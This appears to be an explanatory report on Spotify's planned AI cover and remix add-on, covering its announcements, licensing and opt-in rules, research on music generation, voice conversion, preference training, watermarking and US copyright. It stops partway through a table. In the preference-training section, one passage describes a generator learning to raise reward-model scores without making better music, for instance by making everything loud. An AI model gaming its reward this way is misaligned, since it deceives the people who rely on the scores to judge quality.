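# Spotify's planned AI remix and cover service

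## What is Spotify planning, and how much of it is confirmed?

Spotify, the Swedish audio-streaming company, is developing a tool that would let subscribers make covers and remixes of songs with generative AI. Generative AI learns patterns from a large body of material, in this case music, and produces new material of the same kind. Spotify plans to sell the tool as an add-on to Premium, its paid subscription, and to offer only songs whose artists and songwriters have agreed to take part. According to the *Financial Times*, a subscriber might, for example, turn a folk song into a dance track or make a version in which a different artist seems to be singing.

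Spotify announced the add-on on 21 May 2026 but has not yet released it, and by early December had not given a price or release date. The widely reported launch in the first quarter of 2027 and price of $4 to $5 a month come from unnamed sources in a *Financial Times* article of 30 October 2026. Those sources warned that neither was final, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026), and Spotify declined to comment to the newspaper.

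### Listeners, companies and copyrights

Free listeners on Spotify hear advertisements, while Premium subscribers pay monthly to listen without them. *Spotify Q3 2026* (Houghton, 2026) reports 788 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, with 306 million Premium subscribers. Only subscribers could buy the add-on. All Spotify users, including free listeners, will be able to play the tracks that subscribers make with it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal* (2026).

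Several kinds of company stand between a musician and a streaming service. A record label pays for recordings and markets them, and in return it usually owns or controls them. "The majors" are the three largest groups, Universal Music Group, Sony Music Group and Warner Music Group. A distributor delivers finished recordings to services such as Spotify, often for musicians who have no label. TuneCore, which belongs to the independent music company Believe, does this for people who release their own work. A music publisher licenses songs for songwriters and collects the money those songs earn. Kobalt is an independent publisher, and the majors have their own publishing arms. Merlin negotiates licences collectively for thousands of independent labels and distributors.

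Labels and publishers are separate businesses because every recorded song has two copyrights. The recording right protects one recording, and a label usually holds or controls it. The song right protects the melody and lyrics, and it belongs to the songwriters and their publishers. Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You" and released her recording in 1974, and Whitney Houston released another in 1992. The two recordings share one song right but have separate recording rights, so a licence for Houston's recording does not cover Parton's. A rights holder is anyone who can license either kind of right.

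Houston's version is a cover, a new performance of an existing song. A remix changes an existing recording, for instance by putting a faster beat under the original vocal. Spotify uses both words for what subscribers will make with the add-on, and either can be called a "fan-made version". Spotify announced that its first licensing agreements for the add-on, with Universal, covered both recorded music and music publishing.

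### From "Music Pro" to a separate add-on

The idea first became public in February 2025, when Bloomberg reported that Spotify was considering a "Music Pro" tier costing up to $5.99 a month on top of the normal fee. Music Business Worldwide later recounted that the tier's perks for devoted fans would include an AI remix tool. Spotify has since made the tool a separate product. If the more recent price reports are right, the tool alone would cost nearly as much as the highest price reported for Music Pro, though Spotify has confirmed neither price.

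Spotify made its first public commitments on 16 October 2025, when it announced plans for "artist-first" AI music products in *Sony Music Group, Universal Music Group, Warner Music Group, Merlin, and Believe* (2025). The company promised to sign agreements before launching anything, to let artists and rights holders choose whether and how to participate, and to pay and credit them. It also promised that its AI tools would not replace human artistry. It had already started building a research lab and a product team, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to develop ‘artist-first’ AI music products*.

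In that announcement, Spotify described principles and did not yet name a cover or remix tool. All three major labels appeared as partners, and the heads of Sony Music and Warner Music supplied approving statements, but a partnership to develop products is a weaker commitment than a licence to use a catalogue in one of them. A year later, Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner over the add-on, according to the *Financial Times*.

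Spotify gave more detail on 10 February 2026, during its quarterly earnings call with financial analysts. Gustav Söderström, one of its two chief executives, divided AI music into wholly new songs and "derivatives", meaning new takes on existing music. SoundGuys' *Spotify wants to let fans create AI remixes and covers* (2026) reports that he said Spotify had the technology for derivatives ready. He said the obstacle was the lack of a "rights framework", an agreed set of permissions and payments. The other chief executive, Alex Norström, said on the same call that no rights holder opposed Spotify's vision, but the company did not yet have a licence to announce.

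Söderström did not give a schedule that spring either. heise's *Spotify plans AI feature for remixing existing songs* summarised his interview with the technology newsletter *Sources*, in which he said Spotify was taking the legal route. The newsletter also reported that Spotify had already concluded some advance licence agreements, but the company did not announce any until May.

Spotify formally announced the tool on 21 May 2026 at its Investor Day in New York, a strategy presentation for shareholders and analysts. In a joint release, Spotify and Universal said the tool would use generative AI, launch as a paid add-on for Premium users, and let fans make covers and remixes of songs "from participating artists and songwriters". They described the income from it as additional to what artists and songwriters already earn on Spotify. The release didn't include a price, date or list of countries,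 or explain the technology. The two companies also didn't say whether subscribers could download fan-made versions or publish them elsewhere.

In that day's presentations, Charlie Hellman, Spotify's head of music, argued that AI was already producing a surge of reworkings of existing songs, and that without a system of rights artists could lose control of their work while others profited from it. Norström and Söderström made a commercial argument, telling investors that Spotify has no average user and therefore wants a range of extra products to sell to the people who use it most. One example is Audiobooks+, an existing add-on that gives subscribers more listening hours, which Spotify expected to reach $100 million in annualised revenue by July (Spotify, 2026). The paid add-on format is one of the more dependable parts of the remix plan because it follows from a general pricing strategy that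 Spotify has explained to its shareholders.

Spotify had announced a licensing agreement and a future product, but some coverage in May gave the impression that the tool already existed. In the dance-music magazine *Mixmag*, Ross's *Spotify faces backlash over launch of paid Premium AI remix tool* (2026) said that Spotify had launched it the week before. Engadget's *Spotify and Universal are building an AI tool for covers and remixes* (2026) correctly described the tool as unreleased and noted that the companies had given no launch window.

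On the next earnings call, on 4 August, Söderström said that Spotify would release a research preview to a subset of its users before the full launch. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify says it doesn’t need deals with all the majors* (2026), he said that people in the preview would compare remixes and say which they preferred, and that Spotify would use their answers to improve its model. He said that the company would launch the tool "when it's ready", that more work remained, and that the product would take time to become a material source of revenue. He also said that Spotify did not need all three majors to join before it could start.

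These remarks change how to read Söderström's claim in February that the technology was ready. Software can make a passable remix and still need many thousands of human judgements before the results are good enough to charge for. By August, licensing was evidently no longer the only obstacle to a launch, since he was describing further work on the model.

Spotify's use of the phrase "research preview" for another product gives some idea of what to expect. At Investor Day, the company announced Studio, a desktop application that generates personal audio such as daily briefings, and said it would release it as a research preview for Premium users in more than 20 countries. Studio is part of Spotify Labs, where the company releases experiments. Spotify warns on the Labs website that only some of the ideas there will become features. In August 2026, the site listed Studio but not the remix tool.

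### The *Financial Times* report of 30 October

The *Financial Times* was the first to report a price and launch quarter for the add-on, on Friday 30 October 2026. People familiar with Spotify's plans told the newspaper that the company aimed to launch in the first quarter of 2027 and might unveil the product around the Grammy Awards on 7 February. One of them said it would cost $4 to $5 a month on top of Premium, a price that Music Business Worldwide reported Spotify was considering.

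The sources also described features that Spotify had not mentioned in its announcements. They said the company was building a way to include fan-made versions in playlists and would credit plays of those versions to the original tracks in its charts. Under this plan, if a subscriber's dance version of an old ballad became popular on a shared playlist, the ballad would climb Spotify's chart. The sources were describing the charts that Spotify compiles from its own data, and the companies behind national charts might not count such plays the same way.

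Many other outlets repeated these details within days, but everything published about the date and the price traces back to one *Financial Times* article, and the price to one person. Reuters carried the story the same day, in a dispatch published by Deccan Chronicle as *Spotify Targets 2027 Launch For AI Remix Service* (2026). It attributed every new fact to the *Financial Times* and added only that Spotify had not immediately responded to a Reuters request for comment. TechSpot's *Spotify plans to let users remix artists' songs using AI next year* (2026) also relied on the newspaper's report, although its headline presented the price of up to $5 extra as fact.

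This is still reasonable evidence of what Spotify intended in October. The newspaper spoke to more than one person, and their account agrees with the public record where the two overlap. Both describe a paid product for existing subscribers, with artists choosing whether to take part and agreements signed with some companies but not others. The account is much weaker evidence of what will happen in 2027, because Spotify can change the launch date or price without breaking any public promise, and the sources said both might change.

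The table sorts the main claims by who made them.

| Claim about the add-on | Who made it | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Premium subscribers will pay extra for it | Spotify, 21 May 2026 | Confirmed |
| It covers only participating artists and songwriters | Spotify, 21 May 2026 | Confirmed |
| It uses generative AI | Spotify, 21 May 2026 | Confirmed, without technical detail |
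| Some users will get a research preview first | Söderström, 4 August 2026 | Confirmed, without a date |
| All Spotify users can play fan-made versions | Music Business Worldwide, 21 May 2026 | Reported; absent from Spotify's release |
| Fan-made versions earn money for the original artists | Söderström, 9 September 2026; *Financial Times* sources | Confirmed in outline, without rates |
| One artist can appear to cover another's song | *Financial Times* | Unconfirmed |
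| Launch in the first quarter of 2027 | *Financial Times* sources | Unconfirmed; not final |
| Unveiling around the Grammys on 7 February 2027 | *Financial Times* | Unconfirmed |
| Price of $4 to $5 a month | One *Financial Times* source | Unconfirmed; not final |
| Fan-made versions can go into playlists | *Financial Times* sources | Unconfirmed |
| Plays count towards the original in Spotify's charts | *Financial Times* sources | Unconfirmed |

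Söderström had already spoken publicly about paying original artists, so that part of the plan does not rest on the *Financial Times* report alone. At a Goldman Sachs investor conference on 9 September, he said that a fan's remix would increase the original artist's share of the streaming pool, the revenue that Spotify divides among rights holders. He gave no rates and did not explain how a label, a publisher and a performer would split the money.

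It is less clear whether the plan includes the example of one artist singing another's song. Spotify has promised covers, and a cover is a new performance, so some voice has to sing it. Söderström said in August that the company's products were about real artists "with real voices", but he was speaking of remixes, which can keep the original singer throughout. Spotify has not said in its announcements whether a subscriber could choose a second artist's voice, or whether that artist would also have to agree.

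Even the confirmed entries are statements of intention. Spotify's account of Investor Day includes the standard legal warning that actual results may differ materially from its current expectations, and it lists the company's use of AI among the risks.

### Whether artists opt in or opt out

Press reports in May differed on whether artists would have to opt in or opt out. O'Brien (2026) wrote in the *Verge* article *Spotify is launching AI-generated remixes* that artists would be able to opt out, while other reports said that the tool would include only artists who had agreed to it. Spotify could use the songs of a musician who never answered its emails under an opt-out rule, but not under an opt-in rule.

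In its earliest statement, in October 2025, Spotify said that artists and rights holders would choose "if and how to participate", which could describe either an opt-in or an opt-out system. The release of 21 May 2026 is clearer, because Spotify and Universal limited the tool to "participating" artists and songwriters, and Norström said that consent was part of the product's foundation. On the same day, Music Business Worldwide described participation as opt-in, with the tool available only for songs whose artists and songwriters had agreed.

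On the August earnings call, Norström removed most of the remaining doubt about whether the service would be opt-in, saying that Spotify wanted artists "to be consenting their work into this catalog". The agreements that followed fit his description. *Spotify has roped the indie publisher Kobalt into its AI platform* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that Kobalt's artists would be able to opt in, and *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (Hypebot, 2026) described in October the same choice for musicians at Believe and TuneCore.

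A label can license its whole catalogue to Spotify for the add-on, but each artist must also agree to take part. The *Financial Times* reported that artists will make their own decision even where their label has already signed, and that Spotify and Universal have been meeting individual artists to persuade them. Under an opt-out rule, the companies could have included those artists without asking. The phrase "opt out" may have come from the fact that an artist who refuses after their label has signed can seem to be opting out of the label's agreement.

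Spotify has not publicly explained how the rule would apply when the people behind a song disagree, such as when a singer says yes and a co-writer says no. It also has not said whether a performer could allow remixes of one album but not another. The companies repeatedly refer to "artists and songwriters", which suggests that they expect to need agreement from both.

### The position in December 2026

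As of 5 December 2026, Spotify has not publicly announced a price or launch date for the add-on, and there is no sign that it has opened the research preview. Its two chief executives last made substantial statements about the add-on in August and September, before the *Financial Times* article. Spotify has since neither endorsed nor disputed the newspaper's account.

That account implies a tight schedule. The Grammys were nine weeks away, and the first quarter would end in less than four months. In that time, if Spotify kept to the order Söderström described, it would have to release the preview, collect enough comparisons from listeners to improve its model, and then open the product to paying subscribers. It could manage this with a short preview. It could also unveil the preview at the Grammys and begin charging later in the quarter or the year. An outsider who heard of "an unveiling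 in February" might not know whether this meant the preview or the paid product. Söderström's statement that the tool will launch when it is ready is consistent with any of these schedules.

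## How can software change a song's genre or its singer?

Spotify has not published the design of its remix and cover tool. Its executives have discussed how they will improve the model but not how it turns one song into another. University and company researchers have published detailed accounts of similar software. These accounts are the best available guide to how such a tool could work, although Spotify may have built something different and get better results.

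Remixes and covers need different software. An AI remix can keep the singer's recorded voice and put new music around it, while an AI cover needs a newly generated voice over either the original backing music or new music.

### Turning a folk song into a dance track

Suppose a subscriber picks a recording of a woman singing with an acoustic guitar at 92 beats a minute and asks for a dance version at 124. To keep her voice, the software first has to remove the guitar.

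Source separation splits a finished recording into parts such as vocals, drums and bass. This is hard because a recording stores only the sum of its parts. If the voice contributes 3 to the sound wave at some instant and the guitar contributes −1, the file stores 2, which could equally be the sum of 5 and −3. A neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical settings, can estimate the parts well because voices and guitars form different patterns over time. Researchers train it on songs for which they have the separate studio tracks. They add the tracks together, have the network separate the mix, and adjust its settings to reduce the error. Demucs, which Facebook's researchers released in 2019, separated songs into four parts: vocals, drums, bass and everything else.

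Researchers usually score the result in decibels, as 10 × log10(energy of the true part ÷ energy of the error). The 2022 version of Demucs averaged about 9 decibels on a standard test, so the error had about an eighth of the energy of the part. On the folk song, some guitar might remain faintly under the voice, or the network might remove the singer's breaths and the echo of the room along with the guitar. Much of this damage would be audible in a quiet introduction but hidden under a loud drum beat. Software that sorts sound into only four parts also leaves a backing singer on the same track as the lead.

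The voice then has to be sped up by 35% to fit the new beat. Time-stretching software can do this without raising the pitch, but it speeds up everything in the performance, so a vibrato of six pulses a second becomes one of about eight. Spotify already uses a simpler form of this step in Running Mode, which it began releasing in late July. Söderström said on the August earnings call, transcribed in Spotify (2026), that Running Mode stretches the beats of existing songs to match a runner's pace and mixes the songs together.

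The next step is to generate the new music. Most systems work on a compressed version of the audio, because a four-minute stereo song at CD quality contains about 21 million numbers, far too many for a model to generate one by one. One network, the encoder, turns short slices of audio into a compact code, and another, the decoder, turns the code back into sound. The code can consist of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list, or latent vectors, which are short lists of numbers that can take any value. MusicGen, a music generator that Meta released in 2023, used 200 tokens for each second of music, or 48,000 for four minutes. Compression discards detail, so the decoder produces a plausible cymbal crash or consonant instead of the exact one. A remix tool could avoid this loss in the vocal by generating only the backing this way and adding the singer's original recording afterwards.

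*SongEcho* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the generating step in detail. It adapts ACE-Step, an openly available model that makes whole songs from lyrics and a few style tags, to follow an existing tune. During ACE-Step's training, the software blends the latent vectors of a real song, x, with random noise, z, in the proportion (1 − σ)x + σz. When σ is 0.2 the song dominates, and when σ is 1 only noise remains. The network learns to estimate the song from the blend, the lyrics and the tags. To make a new song, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

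SongEcho adds the melody at every layer of that network. The software measures the original singer's pitch 100 times a second and turns the measurements into two sets of numbers, γ and β. It then replaces a value h inside the network with (1 + γ)h + β. For example, if h = 2, γ = 0.5 and β = −0.4, the new value is 2.6. Both γ and β start at zero, so ACE-Step works exactly as before when training begins, then gradually learns to follow the tune.

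The right correction also depends on the network's current state, because ACE-Step has already begun to form its own tune from the lyrics and tags by the time the melody is added. Li and colleagues therefore calculate γ and β from both the melody and that state. Including the state mainly improved the sound rather than the tune. Without it, a measure of how far the generated audio differed from the reference songs rose from 42 to 75, while the share of moments at which the generated voice was within half a semitone of the right pitch fell only from 71% to 68%.

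For the dance version, the software would turn a subscriber's request into a pitch contour, the lyrics, and tags such as "house, synthesiser, energetic". It can change the tempo by squeezing the contour in time and the key by moving it up or down. Neither change damages the sound, because the contour is only a list of pitches. But SongEcho then generates a new singer as well as new instruments, so its output is a dance cover without the original woman's voice. A remix tool would have to take her separated vocal as input and generate only the backing. Söderström's promise of "real artists with real voices" in remixes fits this second design better, although he has not said which one Spotify uses.

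The new genre can also conflict with the old tune. Li and colleagues found that when the tags and the melody conflicted, their model followed the melody. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), on a song generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes two settings. One gives the model the melody of every section that has lyrics, and the other gives it a single representative melody for each type of section, such as one for all the choruses. The researchers tested both on 200 AI-generated songs and 200 openly licensed ones, half in English and half in Chinese. The first setting followed the original tune more closely. The second generally followed the requested style better, and on the openly licensed songs it also produced clearer words and better musicality on most measures. A subscriber who wants to turn a folk song into a convincing dance track may have to accept a less faithful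 melody.

The last step in a remix is mixing, when the software lines up the voice with the new beat, sets the volume of each part and adds effects such as echo so that the parts sound as if they were recorded in the same room. Any guitar still audible under the vocal can clash with the new chords, and a singer who slowed down at the end of each line will fall out of time with a steady drum machine. SongEcho largely avoids these problems because it generates the voice and the instruments together.

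### How listeners rated generated covers

Li and colleagues asked 33 people, 15 of them with a musical background, to rate covers from SongEcho and two other methods that add melody control to ACE-Step. The listeners had the original song and the style prompt for comparison. For overall preference, on a scale from 1 to 5, SongEcho averaged 3.82 among those with a musical background and 3.94 among the others. The next best method averaged 3.10 and 3.16.

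The lyrics in SongEcho's covers were less reliable than the ratings would lead you to expect. An automatic transcriber got 30% of the phonemes wrong (the separate sounds that make up words, such as the three in "love"). Some of those errors came from the transcriber, which also makes mistakes with singing. But ACE-Step, the underlying model, had a 42% error rate without melody control, so the weak lyrics came partly from that model.

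The researchers trained SongEcho on 69,379 songs made with Suno, an AI music service, because copyright restricts the use of real recordings. They also tested it on AI-generated songs, which they acknowledge lack the expressive subtlety of human singing. Training on only 1,000 songs gave a pitch score of 65%, compared with 71% for the full set. Teaching an existing generator to follow a melody may therefore not need a very large licensed catalogue, although training the original generator does.

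Lee, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *MPEcho*, tried to reduce errors in the sung words. They retrained SongEcho on Chinese songs, where its phoneme error rate was 46% and its pitch score 58%, both worse than in the original study. The gap shows that a favourable result on one catalogue may not carry over to another, but it does not measure how much harder real music is, because the two studies used different languages, songs and transcribers.

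Lee and colleagues addressed this by telling the model exactly when each phoneme starts and ends. A singer may hold the vowel in "love" for two seconds and each consonant for a tenth of a second. If the model works in steps of a tenth of a second, the software repeats the code for the vowel 20 times and uses the code for each consonant once. They built a separate program to find these timings in a recording. Its average error was 33 milliseconds, compared with 234 for an established tool. When they used the timing of whole words instead, the phoneme error rate rose to 71%.

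They then asked 25 listeners to rate four versions of the system from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| What controlled the cover | Melody match | Natural voice | Overall | Phoneme errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melody only (SongEcho) | 3.36 | 2.80 | 2.92 | 45.6% |
| Phonemes only | 1.90 | 2.57 | 2.39 | 22.9% |
| Melody and phonemes | 3.62 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 18.7% |
| Melody and phonemes, with separate strength settings | 3.88 | 3.59 | 3.57 | 17.9% |

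The strength settings in the last row control a technique called guidance. The software runs the model with and without an instruction and exaggerates the difference between the two results. If a value is 1.0 without the style prompt and 1.2 with it, a strength of 5 multiplies the difference by 5, giving 1.0 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.0. Lee and colleagues used strengths of 15 for the style prompt, 7.5 for the lyrics, and 5 for the melody and phonemes together. Listeners preferred this to the simpler guidance that SongEcho used, with overall scores of 3.57 and 3.21.

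An average of 3.57 is good for a research system, but neither study had listeners compare the covers with professional ones or say whether they would pay to make them. MPEcho also handles only one singer at a time, which rules out duets and most vocal harmony. Commercial systems may well do better, but mispronounced words would still be a serious fault in a cover tool because the subscribers most likely to buy it already know the lyrics.

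### Giving a song to another singer

In the second example, a subscriber wants a named artist to appear to sing someone else's song, which the *Financial Times* says the add-on might allow. With SongEcho, Li and colleagues could choose a male or female voice but not a particular person's. They suggest borrowing a component from voice conversion, which replaces the sound of one singer's voice with another's while keeping the words and tune.

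To change the singer, a typical system first isolates the original vocal, a step called source separation. One network then identifies the speech sounds at each moment, and a pitch tracker records the melody. Another network converts a recording of the new singer into a list of numbers that describes the voice. A decoder combines the speech sounds, melody and voice description into a new vocal, which the software mixes with the original backing. "Zero-shot" systems can do this from a sample of a singer who was not in their training data, without further training.

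The second singer may also have a different vocal range. Moving a tune up an octave doubles every frequency, so a note at 110 hertz goes to 220, and the tune stays in the same key as the backing. If the singer needs the tune five semitones higher instead, the software has to move the backing too, which can make the instruments sound artificial.

Each stage adds errors. A network trained on ordinary speech can misidentify a vowel that a singer holds for several seconds. A pitch tracker can mistake a harmony or an echo for the lead voice, or place a note an octave too high. The list of numbers that describes the second singer captures tone better than habits, so timing, breathing and ornament mostly come from the first singer. If software put Houston's voice on Parton's 1974 recording, the result would have Houston's tone and Parton's phrasing. Houston's own cover also changed the phrasing,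 and Li and colleagues say their system cannot make changes of this kind.

Researchers therefore have to test several qualities separately. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes how an international contest did this. Listeners rated naturalness from 1 to 5 and compared each converted clip with two others to judge singing style. To judge identity, they heard three real recordings of the target singer and rated on a four-point scale whether the converted clip was by the same person. Each system received 480 ratings. A tool could do well on identity but badly on style, which a fan of the artist would probably notice.

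Voice conversion is harder outside the laboratory, because the vocal is taken from a finished song and may still contain traces of instruments. *R2-SVC* (2025) addressed this problem by training its system on examples that imitate such damage. Listeners rated its converted voices about as similar to the target singer as those from Seed-VC, a leading open system, but noticeably more natural, with less pitch distortion and less loss of detail. The advantage was greatest on difficult recordings, though one of the changes that helped with them may have slightly worsened results on clean ones. *YingMusic-SVC* (2025) measured the same problem by testing its system on the true isolated lead vocal, mixed vocals, and a lead vocal prepared by the researchers' own method.

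Other researchers are working on the missing style, which is evidently harder to change than the singer's identity. *ProSing* (2026) keeps the singer and changes the technique, for example by making the voice breathier. When the system had to combine several techniques, 28 listeners rated their quality at only 2.91 out of 5. In a separate test on 36 Chinese clips, speech-recognition software misread 27.6% of the characters after conversion, compared with 23.5% in the original recordings. The pitch also moved by a typical 167 cents, or one and two-thirds semitones, although this measure gives extra weight to occasional large mistakes.

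The technology needs only a recording of the second artist, so any requirement for that artist's consent has to come from the law or from rules that Spotify builds into the tool.

### How fans' choices would train the model

Spotify has said more about training than about any other part of the technology. In the research preview, fans of an artist would remix that artist's songs and choose the better of two results. Spotify would use these choices as preference data for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. In August, Söderström described the preview as the step that guarantees the product will be very good, and said, "This is not a test of the product," according to Spotify's transcript.

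Fans say only which remix they prefer, so the software needs a way to turn choices into scores. The standard method trains a second network, called a reward model, to give every remix a score r. The chance that a listener prefers remix A to remix B is then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives a dance remix of the folk song a score of 1.2 and a reggae remix 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula predicts that 69% of listeners will choose the dance remix. It would predict 50% if the scores were equal and 88% if the dance remix scored 2 points higher. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

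The reward model is trained on listeners' choices. For each choice, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the listener picked. If a fan picks the dance remix, which the model gave a 69% probability, the penalty is 0.37. If the fan picks reggae, which it gave only 31%, the penalty is 1.17, and training makes a larger change to the two scores, moving them closer together. After many thousands of choices, the scores reflect what listeners tend to like.

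Spotify would then adjust the remix generator to produce music with higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the generator's behaviour changes too much, because it can otherwise learn to get higher scores from the reward model without making better music. For example, people often prefer the louder of two similar clips, so a test that doesn't match their volume could teach the generator to make everything loud.

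Google researchers tried this method on music before Spotify announced its plans. For *MusicRL* (Cideron et al., 2024), they released a model that turned written descriptions into music, and recorded 300,000 choices its users made between pairs of clips. Raters preferred the version trained on those choices to the original. Their favorite was a version also trained on separate scores for sound quality and for how well the music matched the description. Those two qualities explained only part of what people preferred, which supports Söderström's view that there is something to learn from asking listeners directly.

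More recently, *YingMusic-SVC* applied reinforcement learning to voice conversion. It uses a type in which a model produces several outputs for the same request and is trained towards those that score above the group's average. A program can score the outputs, for instance by checking pitch or the clarity of the words. Spotify could score qualities like these automatically and ask listeners only about matters of taste.

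According to Music Business Worldwide, Söderström argued that Spotify has an advantage over its rivals because it can draw on 777 million users for this training. Only some of them will use the preview, but Spotify would not need many. If 1% of its 306 million Premium subscribers each made ten comparisons, it would have about 30 million comparisons, a hundred times as many as Google collected. The cost of generating two remixes for every comparison is a stronger limit than the number of willing fans.

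Having many users helps, but comparisons between remixes have two limits that more users do not remove. First, fans can choose only between remixes the model can already make. If it slurs the consonants in both, their choice will not teach it to pronounce them. Second, if 60% of listeners prefer a fast version of the folk song and 40% prefer a slow one, a single reward model will learn to score fast versions higher, and the generator will tend to make fast versions for everyone. Spotify can address this second problem better than most companies because it already models individual taste from what people play. It could train a reward model that gives different scores for different listeners.

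Fans' preferences can also conflict with the artist's. Listeners might enjoy a cheerful dance version of a song about a death in the singer's family, and every vote for it would push the model towards making more versions like it. Söderström said that artists would choose which songs to make available, but he did not describe any way for them to judge the resulting versions, and the training method he outlined uses only fans' choices.

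Having 777 million users should help Spotify learn what listeners like, but not what artists will accept. Spotify could therefore add the artist's judgement to the calculation. Suppose fans' choices give a cheerful version a score of 1.2 and a slow one 0.4, while a second reward model, trained on the artist's decisions, gives them −2 and 0.5. If the artist's score counts for half as much as the fans', the totals are 0.2 and 0.65, and the slow version wins. An artist could supply far fewer examples than millions of fans, so firm rules might work better than a learned score for anything the artist strongly objects to. Spotify has not announced either measure.

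### Tracing a fan-made version to its source

Artists also need a reliable link between a fan-made version and their song if they are to receive credit and payment. This is simple inside Spotify, where the software can label each new version with the track the subscriber selected and count every play. It becomes difficult when a version leaves the service, which can happen even if Spotify offers no download button, because anyone can record the sound coming out of a phone.

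One solution is a watermark, a signal that software hides in the audio. In a simple design, the software creates a long sequence of +1s and −1s from a secret key and adds it to the music at a very low volume. A detector with the same key multiplies the recording by the sequence and averages the result. The products nearly cancel out in ordinary music but add up when the watermark is present. Ten seconds of CD-quality audio contain 441,000 samples in each channel. Over that many samples, a watermark with 1% of the music's typical amplitude would produce a result 6.6 times as large as the usual random variation, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

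However, the detector has to line up its sequence with the recording. Speeding up those ten seconds by 1% moves the end by more than 4,000 samples and defeats this simple design. Better watermarks can survive some changes of speed, compression and re-recording, but passing the song through another AI model would rebuild the sound and might leave out the watermark.

Audio fingerprinting software can identify a recording without a hidden signal. It picks out distinctive points in the audio, such as the strongest frequencies at particular moments, and compares them with a database. It can recognise an exact copy of a fan-made version if Spotify has added that version to the database. It may fail to connect a remix with the original recording because the tempo and instruments have changed, and it can't match a new cover to the original recording because the cover contains none of that recording's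 audio. Software that compares melodies can connect the cover to the song, even in another key. A melody match can point to the owners of the song right, but it can't establish whether anyone used a particular recording.

Universal is linked to patents that combine several of these methods with rules set by artists. Music IP Holdings, which grew out of Universal's 2025 partnership with the patent firm Liquidax Capital, owns the patents, and Universal employees are among the inventors. Music Business Worldwide's *Inside the UMG-backed patent portfolio targeting AI music derivatives* (2026) examined three of the filings. The earliest describes a system in which a user requests a new version of a song, AI generates it, and another model calculates an "approval score" from the owner's preferences. If the version passes, the system adds a watermark and a server controls how people may use the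 version. The server can later withdraw permission by letting the watermark expire.

A second patent, granted in September 2025, adds a check before the AI generates anything. Its example is a vegetarian artist who doesn't want their voice or style in songs about eating meat. The artist's label could record this preference in advance, and the system would then look for the subject in both the user's request and the finished song. When it rejects a version, it can give the user the reason so that they can try again. The patent also describes replacing the lead vocal in a recording with the voice of another artist "who has consented to such transformations", and logging the choice so that both artists are paid.

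These designs would only partly answer the objection that fans' choices alone ignore the artist. An approval score predicts what an artist would accept, but the artist might never hear the version. Rules can block a named subject more easily than a bad joke or an ugly arrangement. Watermarks also depend on other services cooperating. The patent proposes contracts that would require streaming services and social networks to scan uploads and enforce the rules, but a site without such a contract could ignore them. The filings describe inventions but do not show how well they work.

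Rights holders may also search for copies themselves. In *How will the major labels overcome the copyright threat from AI music* (2026), Music Business Worldwide predicted that the major music companies would use AI to find infringing music online and send legal letters to the people responsible. It based this prediction on two US patent applications published in February 2026.

Music IP Holdings has since begun licensing its technology. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG-backed Music IP Holdings unveils AI music patent portfolio* reported that the company announced more than 24 patents in September 2026, with another 50 pending. The portfolio covers walled gardens, where AI-made tracks must stay on the service, and open systems, where tracks can leave the service with watermarks that identify them. The first two licensees were Udio, an AI music company, and GRAI, a social streaming service.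 The announcement did not name Spotify as a licensee, and Spotify has not said how it will mark or trace fan-made versions.

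## Whose permission does an AI cover or remix need?

Under US law, a fan-made version can need permission from the recording's owner, the song's owners, and the singer whose voice people hear. The permissions Spotify needs depend on what its software keeps from the original. If the software keeps the recorded vocal, Spotify needs the label's agreement. If every sound is new, Spotify may not need that agreement, but it still needs a licence for the song.

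### Three versions of the folk song

Suppose three subscribers choose the same folk song. The first asks for a dance version that keeps the vocal from the existing recording. The second wants a new recording sung by an AI voice that doesn't resemble anyone in particular. The third wants a new recording in the voice of a famous singer who has never performed the song.

Under section 106 of U.S. copyright law, only a copyright owner may do or authorise certain things, including copying a work, distributing copies, performing it publicly and preparing "derivative works" based on it. A derivative work recasts, transforms or adapts an earlier one, as a musical arrangement does, so the last of these rights, in section 106(2), is in effect an adaptation right. A House of Representatives committee explained in its report on the 1976 statute that a person can infringe this right without recording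 anything, for instance by improvising. All three versions of the folk song use its tune and words, so they all need a licence under the song right.

The adaptation right in a recording is narrower. Section 114(b), printed in OpenJurist's *17 USC 114*, limits it to new works that rearrange, remix or otherwise alter "the actual sounds fixed in the sound recording". A recording made entirely of other sounds does not infringe, even if those sounds imitate the original. According to the committee's notes, which Counsel Stack reproduces, this holds even when one performer copies another's performance as exactly as possible. A tribute band can therefore release a note-for-note cover of a hit without asking the label that owns the original recording, as long as the band has a licence for the song.

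The dance version clearly uses the label's recording. The software has removed the guitar and sped up the vocal by 35%, but the listener still hears the woman's recorded performance. Small alterations do not avoid the rule either. In a 1974 *Memorandum Opinion re Jury Instructions*, a US court held that copied recordings infringed even though they had been changed in ways that were insubstantial to the human ear.

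For the cover in a generic voice, the answer depends on how the software works. SongEcho generates new sounds from a pitch contour, lyrics and style tags, much as a session singer works from sheet music. Another system might feed a compressed copy of the whole recording into the generator. A label could then argue that the output carries over its recorded sounds, even though the decoder rebuilt them all. Both systems have to load the original recording to analyse it, and making that copy may also need permission.

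The cover in a famous voice raises the same question about the folk recording. If the software used voice conversion and kept the original backing, Spotify would need permission from the folk recording's label, if only for the guitar. The famous singer's label has no copyright claim merely because the new vocal sounds like its recordings, but the singer may have a claim under laws on voice and likeness.

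| Fan-made version | Recording right | Song right | Singer's right in their voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance version with the original vocal | Permission needed | Permission needed | Usually no separate claim if the label has licensed the recording, though the artist's contract may require consent |
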